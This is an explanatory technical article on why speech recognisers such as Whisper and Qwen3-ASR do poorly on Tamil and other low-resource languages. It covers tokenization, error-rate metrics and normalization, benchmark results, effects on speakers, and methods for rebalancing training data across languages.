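| Language | Units per word in Whisper | Units per word in the language's own vocabulary | Characters per Whisper unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.2 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Malay | 1.9 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Hindi | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Tamil | 7.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
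| Telugu | 13.7 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Whisper writes Tamil roughly one character at a time. In Telugu, it often needs two or more units for a single character, and none of those units means anything alone. Tamil would take even more units per word if the vocabulary had none for Tamil. *BHARATI* (2026), a study of vocabularies for Indian languages, found that a vocabulary without Tamil needs about 16 units per Tamil word, compared with 2.6 once Tamil is included.

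The decoder has more chances to make a mistake when a word is split into more units. If it chose each unit correctly 98% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get 98% of English words right, 86% of Tamil words and 76% of Telugu words. This calculation exaggerates the difference, because small units are often easy to predict. For example, once the decoder has written the first byte of a Telugu character, only a few bytes can follow.

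To test whether better units help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper separately for each of 102 languages. They trained one set of models on transcribed speech alone, and a second set on written text as well, with a new vocabulary for each language. Some languages improved greatly. Gains tended to be largest where the new vocabulary most reduced the number of units per word, though the relationship was only moderate.

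| Character error rate | Telugu | Bengali | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper before fine-tuning | 74.7% | 34.0% | 12.3% |
| Fine-tuned on speech | 62.0% | 53.9% | 67.6% |
| Fine-tuned on speech and text | 60.6% | 67.3% | 78.4% |
| Fine-tuned on speech and text, with new vocabulary | 13.0% | 7.8% | 78.6% |

In Telugu and Bengali, adding text without changing the vocabulary helped little or made results worse, so most of the improvement seems to come from the new units. However, one setting may have exaggerated that improvement. To stop loops, Singh and colleagues prevented the decoder from writing the same sequence of three units twice in a transcript. This rarely matters when a unit is about a word long, but in Whisper's vocabulary three units may be only one or two characters, and such sequences repeat all the time in ordinary spelling. The rule could therefore have damaged the transcripts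 of models that kept that vocabulary.

The Tamil results do not show a benefit from new units. Fine-tuning made Whisper far worse at Tamil with either vocabulary, and Singh and colleagues note that their fine-tuning was sometimes unstable. Their settings probably caused the poor results, because in a pilot with settings chosen for Tamil, fine-tuning on speech alone gave a WER of 31% on FLEURS.

Tamil also has features that make it harder to score well on, whatever the vocabulary. Kumar, Tripathi and Wasnik (2026), in *Overcoming Decoder Inconsistencies in Whisper for Dravidian and Low-Resource Languages*, fine-tuned Whisper on a collection with 172 hours of Tamil and 137 hours of Hindi, yet the WER was 23.9% in Tamil and 10.7% in Hindi. Tamil adds many endings to its words, so the average word in the collection has 8.1 characters, versus 4.0 in Hindi. Each distinct word also occurs less often,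 5.5 times on average versus 18.9, which gives the model fewer chances to learn it.

Word length alone could account for most of this gap. If errors are independent and any wrong character makes the whole word wrong, a Hindi WER of 10.7% corresponds to an error in about 2.8% of characters. At the same rate per character, words of 8.1 characters would have a WER of about 21%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true effect of length is probably smaller. Still, the calculation suggests that the model may transcribe Tamil characters nearly as accurately as Hindi ones, and that WER makes the difference look larger.

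Splitting words into more pieces can even reduce errors if the pieces are meaningful, such as a stem and its endings. When Kumar and colleagues split words this way, WER fell from 23.9% to 19.8% for Tamil but rose slightly for Hindi. They treated this as a diagnostic test rather than a finished method because it depends on further processing of the output.

Experiments with text models support this. *Equity with Efficiency* (Lee, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) compared language models trained on the same text in eleven languages, including Tamil, changing only how the text was divided into units. A method that gave each language a similar number of units did not consistently improve accuracy. The method that divided words by meaning produced the best translations on average, although it needed almost four times as many units as the standard method. So the number of units may matter less than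 whether they correspond to anything the model can reuse.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a language model built for Tamil, reports that the rule Alibaba's Qwen2 uses to find words in text accepts only letters. Tamil vowel signs count as marks, so the rule cuts words at each one before the tokenizer applies its vocabulary. Qwen3-ASR's decoder belongs to the same model family and may have inherited the rule. But most Hindi vowel signs are marks too, and Qwen3-ASR transcribes Hindi well, so the rule can't explain its failure in Tamil.

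### Too little, almost nothing and not supported

People often describe Tamil as a low-resource language that multilingual recognisers handle badly. That description covers three different conditions.

Whisper was trained on too little Tamil, only 136 hours, but it writes the language in the correct script and gets most words right. Its errors are mostly ordinary transcription mistakes, which more data should gradually reduce.

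Whisper supports Telugu and has a token for it, but training on only 4.3 hours of Telugu transcripts left it with a WER of 99%. The line relating training hours to errors is no longer a useful guide for Telugu. The model first has to learn to write the language at all, and MMS shows that a model can learn to write it well.

The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* lists 30 languages that Alibaba's model supports, including Hindi and Malay but not Tamil. The model begins each transcript by naming a language, and it was probably trained on few or no transcripts that name Tamil. Even if it had learned some Tamil, it could therefore name another language and write the rest of the transcript in that one.

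A speech recognition model does not always fail completely on a language it doesn't support. Singh and colleagues ran Qwen3-ASR on all 102 of their languages, and the results for Indian languages show this clearly.

| Language | Supported by Qwen3-ASR | Script | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | yes | Devanagari | 7.3% |
| Marathi | no | Devanagari | 29.3% |
| Nepali | no | Devanagari | 40.1% |
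| Gujarati | no | Gujarati | 92.3% |
| Bengali | no | Bengali | 93.9% |
| Tamil | no | Tamil | 97.7% |
| Telugu | no | Telugu | 101.0% |

Marathi, Nepali, Gujarati and Bengali are all related to Hindi. The model gets most characters right in Marathi and Nepali, which share Hindi's script, but almost none in Gujarati and Bengali, which don't. It presumably recognises many of the sounds in Gujarati and Bengali but writes them in the wrong letters. Urdu fits this explanation too, since it is closely related to Hindi but written in a different script. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of dictation systems, reports a WER of 18.4% in Hindi and 94.7% in Urdu for a Qwen recogniser, though with only 20 clips in each language.

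These results complicate a conclusion that Dang and Ngo drew from Qwen3-ASR's error rates. They took WERs above 120% on Tamil as confirmation that the model's pretraining included very little Tamil. That is plausible, since most of the training data was Chinese and English. But the error rate alone can't establish it, because a model trained on plenty of Tamil would score just as badly if it had learned to write the language in another script. Someone could test which explanation is right by freezing the encoder and training a new decoder on a few hours of Tamil. If the decoder learned quickly, the encoder must already have been able to distinguish the sounds.

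The failure is also specific to this model. *FireRedAudio* (2026), which introduces a competing audio model, reports a WER of 22.8% on Tamil for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, another Alibaba system.

The effect of language-balanced training depends on how much data a language has. A developer can raise the influence of Whisper's 136 hours of Tamil by showing them to the network more often. The same is possible with its 4.3 hours of Telugu, although training would soon repeat the same few speakers many times. If a language has no data, its share $p_\ell$ is zero, and reweighting cannot change that. The developer has to add recordings, and even a few hours may bring a large improvement under any sampling method.

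## How large the gap is and what it means for speakers

Tamil speakers get very different results from different recognisers. As baselines for their own model, Dang and Ngo ran seven released systems, unmodified, on 12 tests in Singapore's four official languages. The table shows three of these systems. Whisper large-v3-turbo is a smaller, faster version of Whisper large-v3, and MERaLiON-2 is much larger and was designed for Singapore.

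| System | English (WER, 2 tests) | Mandarin (CER, 4 tests) | Malay (WER, 2 tests) | Tamil (WER, 4 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 3.0–32.0% | 9.6–17.9% | 8.9–28.5% | 58.1–74.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.3–6.2% | 1.5–9.3% | 10.9–39.0% | 134.6–147.2% |
| MERaLiON-2-10B-ASR | 2.5–4.6% | 3.1–12.0% | 8.6–25.9% | 19.3–31.8% |

MERaLiON-2, which was trained on about 120,000 hours of speech in the four languages, makes roughly one error for every three to five Tamil words. That is far better than the other two, but its lowest Tamil WER is still four times its highest English WER. A regional focus doesn't guarantee accurate Tamil recognition. SeaLLMs-Audio, a model for Southeast Asian languages, has a WER of 105% to 139% on the same Tamil tests.

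Both Qwen3-ASR models are useless in practice for Tamil. The smaller one has a lower word error rate than the larger one, at 121% to 130%, but above 100% a lower rate may only mean that the model output fewer wrong words.

Accuracy also varies widely within English. Whisper's error rate is 3.0% on recordings of people reading audiobooks and 32.0% on the National Speech Corpus, in which Singaporeans speak English in several styles. The second figure is slightly higher than MERaLiON-2's error rate on its hardest Tamil test. Accent, local vocabulary and speaking style could all contribute to the gap between the two English results.

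### Kazakh, Kyrgyz and Uzbek

Kuzmenko and colleagues compared their recogniser, GigaAM Multilingual, with three others on English, Russian and three Central Asian languages. In each cell below, the first figure is the WER on FLEURS, where people read sentences aloud, and the second is the WER on the company's recordings of more natural speech, which do not include English.

| Language | Whisper large-v3 | SeamlessM4T v2 (Meta) | Omnilingual ASR 1B (Meta) | GigaAM Multilingual |
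|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.9% / – | 5.8% / – | 7.1% / – | 9.4% / – |
| Russian | 3.1% / 10.1% | 4.6% / 16.1% | 6.4% / 14.6% | 3.0% / 6.0% |
| Kazakh | 32.4% / 65.2% | 6.8% / 62.9% | 6.6% / 32.2% | 4.4% / 15.8% |
| Kyrgyz | 86.3% / 102.2% | 9.5% / 78.3% | 8.1% / 25.0% | 5.5% / 9.8% |
| Uzbek | 105.4% / 120.6% | 11.9% / 40.0% | 15.4% / 30.2% | 7.3% / 12.7% |

Whisper does not support Kyrgyz, so Kuzmenko and colleagues ran it without a language label. Whisper supports Uzbek, but the original version was trained on almost no Uzbek transcripts.

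Which languages a model recognises best depends on its developer. Whisper's WER on FLEURS is eight times as high in Kazakh as in English, while GigaAM's is less than half as high in Kazakh as in English. Kazakh is evidently not a hard language to recognise. GigaAM may have an advantage on the company's own recordings, because the company crowdsourced both those recordings and some of the model's training data. But GigaAM also has the lowest WER in all three Central Asian languages on FLEURS, which is public.

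The accuracy gap between languages is wider for natural speech than for speech read aloud. SeamlessM4T has a word error rate (WER) of 9.5% on read Kyrgyz, which looks good enough for many uses, but 78.3% on natural recordings. In Russian, its WER rises only from 4.6% to 16.1%. A model trained on little speech in a language may transcribe careful reading well and still fail when people talk normally.

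### Results across 1,600 languages

Meta's Omnilingual ASR supports more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no recogniser had covered before. The largest version of the model had a mean character error rate of 3.1% on the 249 languages for which Meta had more than 50 hours of transcribed speech, and 18.0% on the 546 languages with less than ten hours.

Accuracy differs most between languages with at least about 10 hours of transcribed speech and those with less. Of the 1,130 languages with at least that much, 95% had a character error rate below 10%, compared with 36% of the others. The 881 languages with 10 to 50 hours reached this level as often as those with more, so by this measure a language may need only a modest amount of transcribed speech.

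The measure is lenient, though. If errors fall independently on 10% of characters, about a third of four-character words contain at least one error. At 8.1 characters, the average Tamil word length in Kumar and colleagues' data, 57% of words do. Real errors cluster, so fewer words would be wrong in practice, but a transcript with a CER of 10% can still be poor.

Many of the test recordings are also easy. Recordings from MMS, Meta's earlier project, cover 1,143 of the languages, and the model's mean CER on those recordings is 1.9%. MMS drew on religious recordings, and Dang and Ngo note that conversation is different from these. If a language's only transcribed speech is a reading of scripture, a low error rate is weak evidence of how well the model would transcribe a phone call.

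Meta also compared Omnilingual ASR with Whisper large-v3 on the 81 FLEURS languages that Whisper supports. The mean CER was 5.6% for Omnilingual ASR and 22.6% for Whisper, whose average is high largely because of a group of languages it can barely transcribe. Omnilingual ASR did better in 65 of the 81 languages, but in only 24 of the 34 that are among the world's 50 most spoken. On a separate test of eight well-resourced European languages, Whisper was slightly better, at 2.0% to Omnilingual ASR's 2.4%. Omnilingual ASR's advantage is therefore mainly in languages that Whisper transcribes poorly.

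### Commercial systems on Indian phone calls

In *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) tested 14 recognisers, 11 of them commercial, on 536 hours of unscripted telephone conversation in 15 Indian languages. The Indian online platform Josh Talks recruited and paid more than 36,000 speakers, who talked in pairs about everyday topics, often on cheap phones with unstable connections. The researchers included speech from each region in proportion to its population. They also favoured recordings with rare words, which probably makes the test harder than ordinary conversation.

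The table gives word error rates for 12 of the systems. The scoring accepts valid alternative spellings, so ordinary WERs would be higher.

| System | Hindi | Tamil | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0% | 14.2% | 18.2% |
| Saarika 2.5 (Sarvam) | 6.2% | 14.9% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 6.0% | 15.7% | 21.9% |
| Amazon Transcribe | 6.8% | 19.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 8.3% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
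| Indic Conformer (open source) | 8.2% | 19.9% | 23.7% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 7.7% | 20.4% | 23.0% |
| Omnilingual ASR 7B (open source) | 13.7% | 43.1% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe (OpenAI) | 19.6% | 51.9% | 81.2% |
| AssemblyAI Universal | 19.3% | 57.4% | 105.0% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe (OpenAI) | 33.9% | 64.2% | 69.3% |
| Deepgram Nova 3 | 13.0% | 67.8% | 43.1% |

All 12 systems do worse in Tamil than in Hindi, and all but Deepgram's do worse still in Telugu. But accuracy varies more between systems than between these languages. A Tamil speaker who switched from Deepgram's recogniser to Sarvam's would see errors fall from about two words in three to one in seven. Sarvam is an Indian company, and its newer system scored best in 13 of the 15 languages. Indic Conformer, from the Indian research group AI4Bharat, is free to use and matches Gemini 3 Flash in Tamil.

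Some of the scores reflect complete failures. GPT-4o mini Transcribe has a WER of 296% in Gujarati and 168% in Malayalam, and AssemblyAI's system exceeds 100% in six languages. Bhogale and colleagues attribute the extreme scores to systems that misidentified the language or invented text. Commercial products can therefore fail much as Qwen3-ASR does in Tamil, even in languages their developers say they support.

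Omnilingual ASR's 43% word error rate (WER) in Tamil can be compatible with the mean character error rate (CER) of 7.3% that Meta reports for 22 Dravidian languages. If character errors are independent, a CER of 7.3% in words averaging 8.1 characters corresponds to a WER of about 46%. The Tamil result and Meta's mean come from different recordings, so the two WERs may agree by chance.

### How Tamil scores mislead

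A single Tamil word can express what takes a whole sentence in English. போகமாட்டேன் (*pōkamāṭṭēn*) means "I will not go". If the recogniser gets one vowel wrong and writes போகமாட்டான் (*pōkamāṭṭān*), the meaning becomes "he will not go". The same mistake in English would affect one word in four, a word error rate (WER) of 25%, but in Tamil the only word is wrong, so the WER is 100%.

CER counts this as one error in 11 characters, or 9%, which seems too lenient for a mistake that changes who is speaking about whom. CER can also understate the work of correcting a transcript. Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, point out that on Indian keyboards the user may have to retype a whole word to fix one wrong character.

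The seven best systems in *Voice of India* have error rates 2.4 to 2.8 times as high in Tamil as in Hindi. Word length may explain most of this gap, as it may in Kumar and colleagues' results, but it can't explain why Deepgram's WER is five times as high in Tamil.

#### Missing vowels

Tamil scores can also look far too good, because Whisper's text-cleaning rule replaces vowel signs with spaces. It turns *pōkamāṭṭēn* and *pōkamāṭṭān* into the same string, ப கம ட ட ன, so the WER for the mistake above falls from 100% to zero.

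The rule also understates mistakes in consonants, because it breaks long words into pieces. If a recogniser gets one consonant wrong, one piece is wrong but the others still match. The splitting also gives the reference transcript more "words" than the speaker said, so each error counts for less.

In *What is lost in Normalization?*, Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024) measured the effect of the cleaning rules by scoring the small Whisper model on FLEURS with and without them. They did the same for versions of the model that others had fine-tuned for each language.

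| Language | Drop in WER from cleaning, original model | Drop in WER from cleaning, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.1 points | 4.5 points |
| Finnish | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Hindi | 21.9 points | 10.7 points |
| Tamil | 41.5 points | 21.3 points |
| Malayalam | 152.2 points | 34.1 points |

Cleaning lowered the original model's WER in Tamil from 93.3% to 51.8%. Part of that drop is legitimate, because the uncleaned scores also counted differences in punctuation. The results for English and Finnish suggest that ordinary tidying lowers the WER by three to five points. The rest of the drop in Tamil presumably comes from lost vowel signs and broken words.

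Meta also used Whisper's text-cleaning rules to evaluate MMS and SeamlessM4T, and Hugging Face's widely used software library includes them. According to *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026), the Open ASR Leaderboard (a public ranking of speech recognisers) and the chipmaker NVIDIA's multilingual evaluations still rely on them. A Tamil error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless its publisher explains how they prepared the text.

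#### Correct words that count as errors

Alternative spellings have the opposite effect on the score. A Tamil speaker may use an English word that has several accepted spellings in Tamil script. Writers can also join or separate some words, and write numbers as digits or in full. A standard test has only one reference transcript, so it counts any other valid form as an error.

Bhogale and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro list acceptable variants of the words in an existing test set of Indian speech, and native speakers corrected the lists. The final lists had 97,400 variants for about 31,500 Tamil words, and the new scoring method accepted any listed variant of a word. Across six recognisers, the error rate fell by an average of 14.4 points in Tamil, 5.8 in Hindi and 5.3 in Marathi, so the usual method exaggerates the gap between Tamil and the other two languages.

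It can also exaggerate differences between recognisers. In Tamil, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate fell from 44.4% to 21.5%, while the rate for Canary, a model the researchers had fine-tuned on Indian speech, fell from 27.0% to 17.2%. The gap between them shrank from 17.4 points to 4.3. Gemini had helped to write the lists, which could favour its spellings, although people checked them.

Even two human transcripts of the same recording can differ a great deal. Bhogale and colleagues asked experienced transcribers to correct Canary's output, then compared the results with the original human transcripts. The WER between the two versions averaged 20.4% across 22 languages. Some of the difference came from human mistakes and unclear audio. A recogniser could therefore match one careful transcriber exactly and still appear to get a fifth of the words wrong. The 2% or 3% WER that systems achieve on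 read English is not a realistic target on a test like this.

*Voice of India* uses the same lenient scoring, so its results are not comparable with Dang and Ngo's. The difference in scoring could be much of the reason Sarvam's 14.2% on phone calls looks better than MERaLiON-2's 19% to 32% on mostly read speech.

#### Reading and talking

Another weakness of public tests such as FLEURS is that developers can tune their models to the recordings, deliberately or not. In *Voice of India*, Bhogale and colleagues found that systems with good scores on FLEURS often did much worse on phone calls, particularly in languages with complex words. They keep most of their own recordings private to prevent such tuning.

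The gap between test scores and performance with real callers is partly a fault of measurement and partly one of engineering, though Josh Talks (2026) attributes it to measurement alone. Better tests reveal existing failures, which are much more frequent in some systems than in others. On the same Tamil calls, with the same lenient scoring, error rates range from 14% to 68%.

Error rates on phone speech also vary with sound quality and length. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate, averaged over languages, was 13.4% on the quarter of recordings with the best sound and 23.4% on the quarter with the worst. Amazon's was 10.5% on stretches of speech longer than five seconds and 18.7% on those under two seconds, which give the recogniser little context. Callers often give short answers to automated phone services, so average scores may understate the trouble they have with these services.

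Tests with the same name can differ in difficulty between languages. *Vividh-ASR*, a benchmark that sorts Indian speech by difficulty, groups the Hindi part of Common Voice with studio recordings because it resembles careful reading, but places the Malayalam part in a harder group.

### Consequences for speakers

How much an error matters depends on what the speaker is trying to do. Suppose an automated phone service can act on a request only if it gets every word right, and the request takes ten words in Hindi but six in Tamil, because Tamil words express more. If errors are independent, about 60% of Hindi requests and 40% of Tamil ones would succeed at Sarvam's error rates. At Deepgram's, a quarter of the Hindi requests and about one in 900 of the Tamil ones would succeed. Real services can tolerate some errors and ask callers to repeat themselves, so these figures only illustrate how quickly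 errors add up.

Someone dictating a message can notice *pōkamāṭṭān* and correct it. A deaf viewer cannot check automatic captions against the soundtrack, and a doctor who reads an automatic transcript later may not remember what the patient said. Recognition errors cause these harms, but error rates alone do not measure how often the harms occur.

#### Language, region and accent

Error rates also vary by place. Bhogale and colleagues used four systems that cover all 15 languages and found average error rates ranging from about 4% in Nainital, in northern India, to 44% in Mannarakkat, in the south. The average was below 10% across most Hindi-speaking districts. Each district's figure averages over the languages its people speak, so much of this variation reflects differences in accuracy between languages.

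Even some of the best systems had error rates of 55% to 65% for speakers of Chhattisgarhi, a language of central India, who live in Tamil Nadu. Sarvam Audio and Gemini 3 Pro average about 17% for Chhattisgarhi speakers as a whole, so language alone can't explain the difference. Migrants may pick up a different accent or mix in Tamil words. But the benchmark has only 349 Chhattisgarhi speakers, and probably few of them live in Tamil Nadu, so this result needs confirmation.

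Companies' claims often combine language and accent. Shivam (2026), in *Saaras V3 beats Gemini, GPT-4o on Indian speech benchmarks, says Sarvam AI*, reports Sarvam's announcement that its new model had lower error rates than Gemini and GPT-4o on two tests. IndicVoices contains speech in Indian languages, while Svarah contains English spoken with Indian accents. Accurate transcription of Indian-accented English helps Indians who speak English, but a good score on Svarah doesn't indicate how well the model transcribes Tamil.

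#### People without a usable recogniser

Many languages have no error rate to compare. India has more than 700 languages, and *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) introduces a recogniser for 65 Indian languages and dialects, many of which previously had no publicly available recogniser. CLEAR Global, a non-profit organisation that works on language barriers in crises, estimates in *Collecting voice data for low-resource languages* that around four billion people lack access to voice technology. This estimate does not measure how many people have been harmed by that lack of access.

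The people speech recognition is most likely to leave out may also have the most to gain from it. CLEAR Global's *Language technology for humanitarian action* (2024) notes that it can let people who read little, have impaired vision or are using a second language operate a device by voice. If it fails, they may not be able to type instead. CLEAR Global's guest article for ICTworks, *Voice Isn’t Failing LMICs* (2026), gives the example of parts of Mozambique where 81% of women are not literate and only 20% understand Portuguese, the official language.

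The same article lists several reasons why voice tools fail even in languages they officially support. Models for Portuguese usually work well for speakers from Portugal or Brazil and badly for Angolans and Mozambicans. Better Portuguese data could fix this accent and dialect problem, but it would not help the many Mozambicans who don't speak Portuguese and need tools that support the languages they do speak.

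CLEAR Global also says that speech collections often consist mainly of young men with city accents, which excludes rural women. *Voice of India*, however, found that systems made fewer errors with women than with men, by about three to four points, and more errors with speakers aged 18 to 22 than with those over 45. This is only partly reassuring, because the speakers took part online with their own phones, so the benchmark probably includes few of the rural women CLEAR Global has in mind.

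Public services use recognisers even for languages with very little data. *Improved low-resource Somali speech recognition by semi-supervised acoustic and language model training* (2019) describes a system that the United Nations used in Uganda to monitor radio. A recogniser searched broadcasts for chosen keywords, and analysts reviewed the results to inform humanitarian decisions. The researchers had 1.57 hours of transcribed Somali speech for training, all from phone-in programmes. If such a system misses a keyword, a caller's report of a problem may never reach an analyst, though this risk is inferred from how the system works and has not been observed. Without the recogniser, analysts would probably have heard far fewer broadcasts.

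#### Rohingya

Between 1.8 and 2.8 million people speak Rohingya, according to *How human input can help NLP research meet real-world needs in emergencies* by Kemp, Castillejo and colleagues, which draws on CLEAR Global's work with Rohingya speakers. Rohingya refugees face a serious language barrier even where no speech technology is involved. In a survey of 570 refugees at Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh by the non-profit Internews, cited by Michigan Public (2018), almost two-thirds said they could not communicate with aid providers. Michigan Public describes this as particularly dangerous in health care, where patients need to explain their symptoms and doctors need to explain treatment.

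Aid groups first tackled the problem with a glossary. Devex's *700 words and expressions to help aid workers communicate with Rohingya refugees* describes how Translators without Borders, now part of CLEAR Global, compiled terms in the five languages of the camps. The glossary's app works offline and plays each word aloud. A speech recogniser could do much more, such as letting refugees ask questions in their own words. The survey is good evidence that they need such help, but not that a recogniser has harmed them.

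Kemp and colleagues warn that voice technology could make the exclusion worse if developers rely on assumptions about a language. Developers have to choose which variety of Rohingya to recognise and which script to write it in, and there is no agreed spelling. They also need to check whether the system works as well for women as for men. A good benchmark score can't settle these questions. If Rohingya transcribers spell the same sentence differently, the system's WER depends on whose spelling the researchers choose as the reference. Kemp and colleagues want Rohingya speakers to help decide which transcriptions count as correct and which errors matter most.

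## How training is rebalanced between languages

A developer can make a language count for more in training without collecting any new recordings, by using the existing ones more often. The standard rule starts from the amount of transcribed speech in each language. If language $\ell$ has $n_\ell$ hours, its share of training is

$$p_\ell = \frac{n_\ell^{\,\beta}}{\sum_k n_k^{\,\beta}}$$

The sampling exponent β sets the degree of balancing. At β = 1, each language's share is proportional to its amount of data, which is called natural sampling. At β = 0, every language has an equal share, because any number to the power 0 is 1. Values in between shrink the differences without removing them. If one language has 100 times as much data as another, its share is only 10 times as large at β = 0.5. Whisper's training data had about 3,200 times as much transcribed English as Tamil, and an exponent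 of 0.5 would reduce the ratio of their shares to about 57.

Some speech developers measure data by the number of recordings instead of hours, and *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a study of text models, counts words. The unit can affect the balance between languages. If the Tamil recordings are twice as long as the Mandarin ones, equal numbers of recordings give Tamil twice as much audio.

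### An example with three languages

Suppose a developer has 10,000 hours of English, 2,500 of Mandarin and 100 of Tamil, and has enough compute to train on 12,600 hours of audio, which would cover every recording once. At β = 0.5, the rule takes the square root of each language's hours, giving 100, 50 and 10, which add up to 160. Tamil's share is 10/160, or 6.25%. That is 788 hours of training, so each Tamil recording is used about eight times. The table gives each language's share and, in brackets, the number of passes through its recordings.

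| β | English | Mandarin | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% (1) | 19.8% (1) | 0.8% (1) |
| 0.5 | 62.5% (0.79) | 31.3% (1.6) | 6.25% (7.9) |
| 0.2 | 46.4% (0.58) | 35.2% (1.8) | 18.5% (23) |
| 0 | 33.3% (0.42) | 33.3% (1.7) | 33.3% (42) |

A lower β gives Tamil a steadier influence on the network. An average training step of 256 segments contains two Tamil segments at β = 1, 16 at β = 0.5 and 85 at β = 0. But the rule depends only on how many hours of data each language has, so it also favours languages that need no help. At β = 0.5, English loses 2,125 hours of training, and two-thirds of them go to Mandarin.

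One danger is overfitting, in which the network memorises the Tamil recordings. If training goes through the same 100 hours 42 times, the network can keep lowering its loss by fitting those particular speakers and sentences, while its errors on new speech stop falling or begin to rise. The other danger is that training uses too little of the data from the large languages. At β = 0, training stops after 4,200 hours of English and leaves the other 5,800 hours unused.

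Both problems appeared together when Kannan, Datta and colleagues trained a Google recogniser on nine Indian languages (*Large-Scale Multilingual Speech Recognition with a Streaming End-to-End Model*, 2019). Hindi had 16 million recordings and Urdu, the smallest, had 443,000. One experiment used upsampling, which by their formula raised Urdu's share of the training data from 1.3% to 7% and cut Hindi's from 48% to 26%.

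| Word error rate | After 60,000 steps | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 18.7% | 16.2% |
| Tamil | 25.0% | 22.9% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 24.6% |
| Urdu | 17.7% | 20.4% |

Recognition of Kannada and Urdu, the two languages with the least data, was best at around 60,000 steps and then got worse, while Hindi was still improving, so no single stopping point suited all the languages. Judging by the batch size, training had used each Urdu recording about 40 times by step 60,000 and each Hindi recording about four times. Even with a few hundred thousand recordings in a language, a model can overfit if training repeats them often enough.

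Longer training can sometimes recover some of the accuracy that large languages lose in rebalancing. *Anuvani-LID* (2026) describes a system that identifies Indian languages but does not transcribe them. Changing β from 1 to 0.5 lowered its score on the eight largest languages from 0.949 to 0.935, where 1 is perfect. A second training pass raised the score to 0.943. It also raised the score on the two smallest languages in the test from 0.930 to 0.970, so they had not yet begun to overfit. However, choosing one of a few languages is a much simpler task than transcription, where repetition could start to hurt at quite a different point.

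### Where the rule came from, and how to read β

Speech researchers borrowed the rule from work on text. Google's multilingual BERT, a language model released in 2018, was trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Hugging Face's page on the model notes that training used the larger Wikipedias less than in proportion to their size, and the smaller ones more. *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining* (2019) gives the formula and uses it, with an exponent of 0.5, to sample the text used to build the vocabulary. This makes words in small languages less likely to be split into single characters, as Tamil words nearly are in Whisper.

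*Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (2019), also from Google, adapted the method to a single system translating between English and 102 other languages. It describes the balance by a temperature $T$, which is the inverse of the exponent:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{T}$$

A temperature of T = 1 samples languages in proportion to their data, T = 5 corresponds to β = 0.2, and T = 100 corresponds to β = 0.01, which gives languages nearly equal shares. The researchers compared all three by scoring translations out of English on their overlap with human translations. Raising T from 1 to 5 about doubled the average score of the 25 languages with the least data, from 6.2 to 12.8, and lowered that of the 25 with the most data by 0.6 points, from 28.6 to 28.0. Raising it from 5 to 100 added only 0.1 points for the low-data group and lowered the high-data group's average by another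 0.8. Results like these explain why intermediate values are appealing, at least in translation.

The notation often causes confusion. The 2019 translation paper prints the share as proportional to $p^T$, where $p$ is the natural share, but the exponent must be $1/T$, since raising shares to the power 100 would give almost all of the sampling to the largest language. *Evaluating the Cross-Lingual Effectiveness of Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2019) prints the rule correctly. *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026) explains the most common case, T = 2 (β = 0.5), as sampling in proportion to the square root of each dataset's size. In *Dolphin-CN-Dialect*, Meng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) apply the power rule to Mandarin and its dialects, but they call the exponent itself the temperature, so a higher temperature means less balancing in their paper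 and more in the others. They chose an intermediate value because equal shares risk overfitting on the smallest dialects.

Two early speech papers use a different formula altogether. *Massively Multilingual ASR* (2020), on a recogniser for 50 languages, has a parameter called β that runs from 1 for natural sampling to 0 for equal shares. It isn't an exponent, though. It mixes each language's own amount of data with that of the largest language, $n_{\max}$:

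$$p_\ell \propto \beta\, n_\ell + (1-\beta)\, n_{\max}$$

Kannan and colleagues use the same mixture with the scale reversed, so 0 means natural sampling and 1 means equal shares. The mixture helps small languages far more than the power rule does at the same setting. In the three-language example, a value of 0.5 gives Tamil 24% of training, compared with 6.25% under the power rule. Even their setting of 0.25 would give Tamil 15%, about the same as a power-rule exponent of 0.25.

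### Copying, capping and limiting repeats

A developer can change the collection instead of choosing each language's share. The simplest method is to copy recordings until every language has the same number. Dang and Ngo did this for Singapore's four languages, partly to avoid tuning a temperature.

Copying gives the same shares as β = 0 but uses the recordings more evenly. If software draws English recordings at random and puts each one back before the next draw, about 37% of them will not have come up after as many draws as there are recordings. Going through a copied collection in order includes every recording, but each pass takes longer. In the example, parity means 10,000 hours in each language, or 30,000 hours per pass. A full pass uses all the English, but it takes 2.4 times as long and uses each Tamil recording 100 times. Stopping at 12,600 hours gives 0.42 passes of English and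 42 of Tamil, the same as with β = 0.

Capping removes data from the languages that have the most. In *Multilingual TASU*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept at most 196,000 recordings per language from a collection of audiobooks in eight European languages.

| Language | Recordings available | Recordings used |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2,420,228 | 196,000 |
| German | 469,942 | 196,000 |
| Spanish | 220,701 | 196,000 |
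| Italian | 59,623 | 58,431 |
| Polish | 25,043 | 24,543 |

The cap cut English from 63% of the collection to 18% and raised Polish from 0.6% to 2.2%. No recording repeats within a pass, which reduces the risk of memorisation, and training takes less compute because the collection is less than a third of its original size. But Polish still has only an eighth as many recordings as English. The cap also permanently discards 92% of the English recordings, whereas sampling with a lower exponent can draw different ones on each pass. That loss matters most if the discarded recordings contain accents or subjects missing from the rest.

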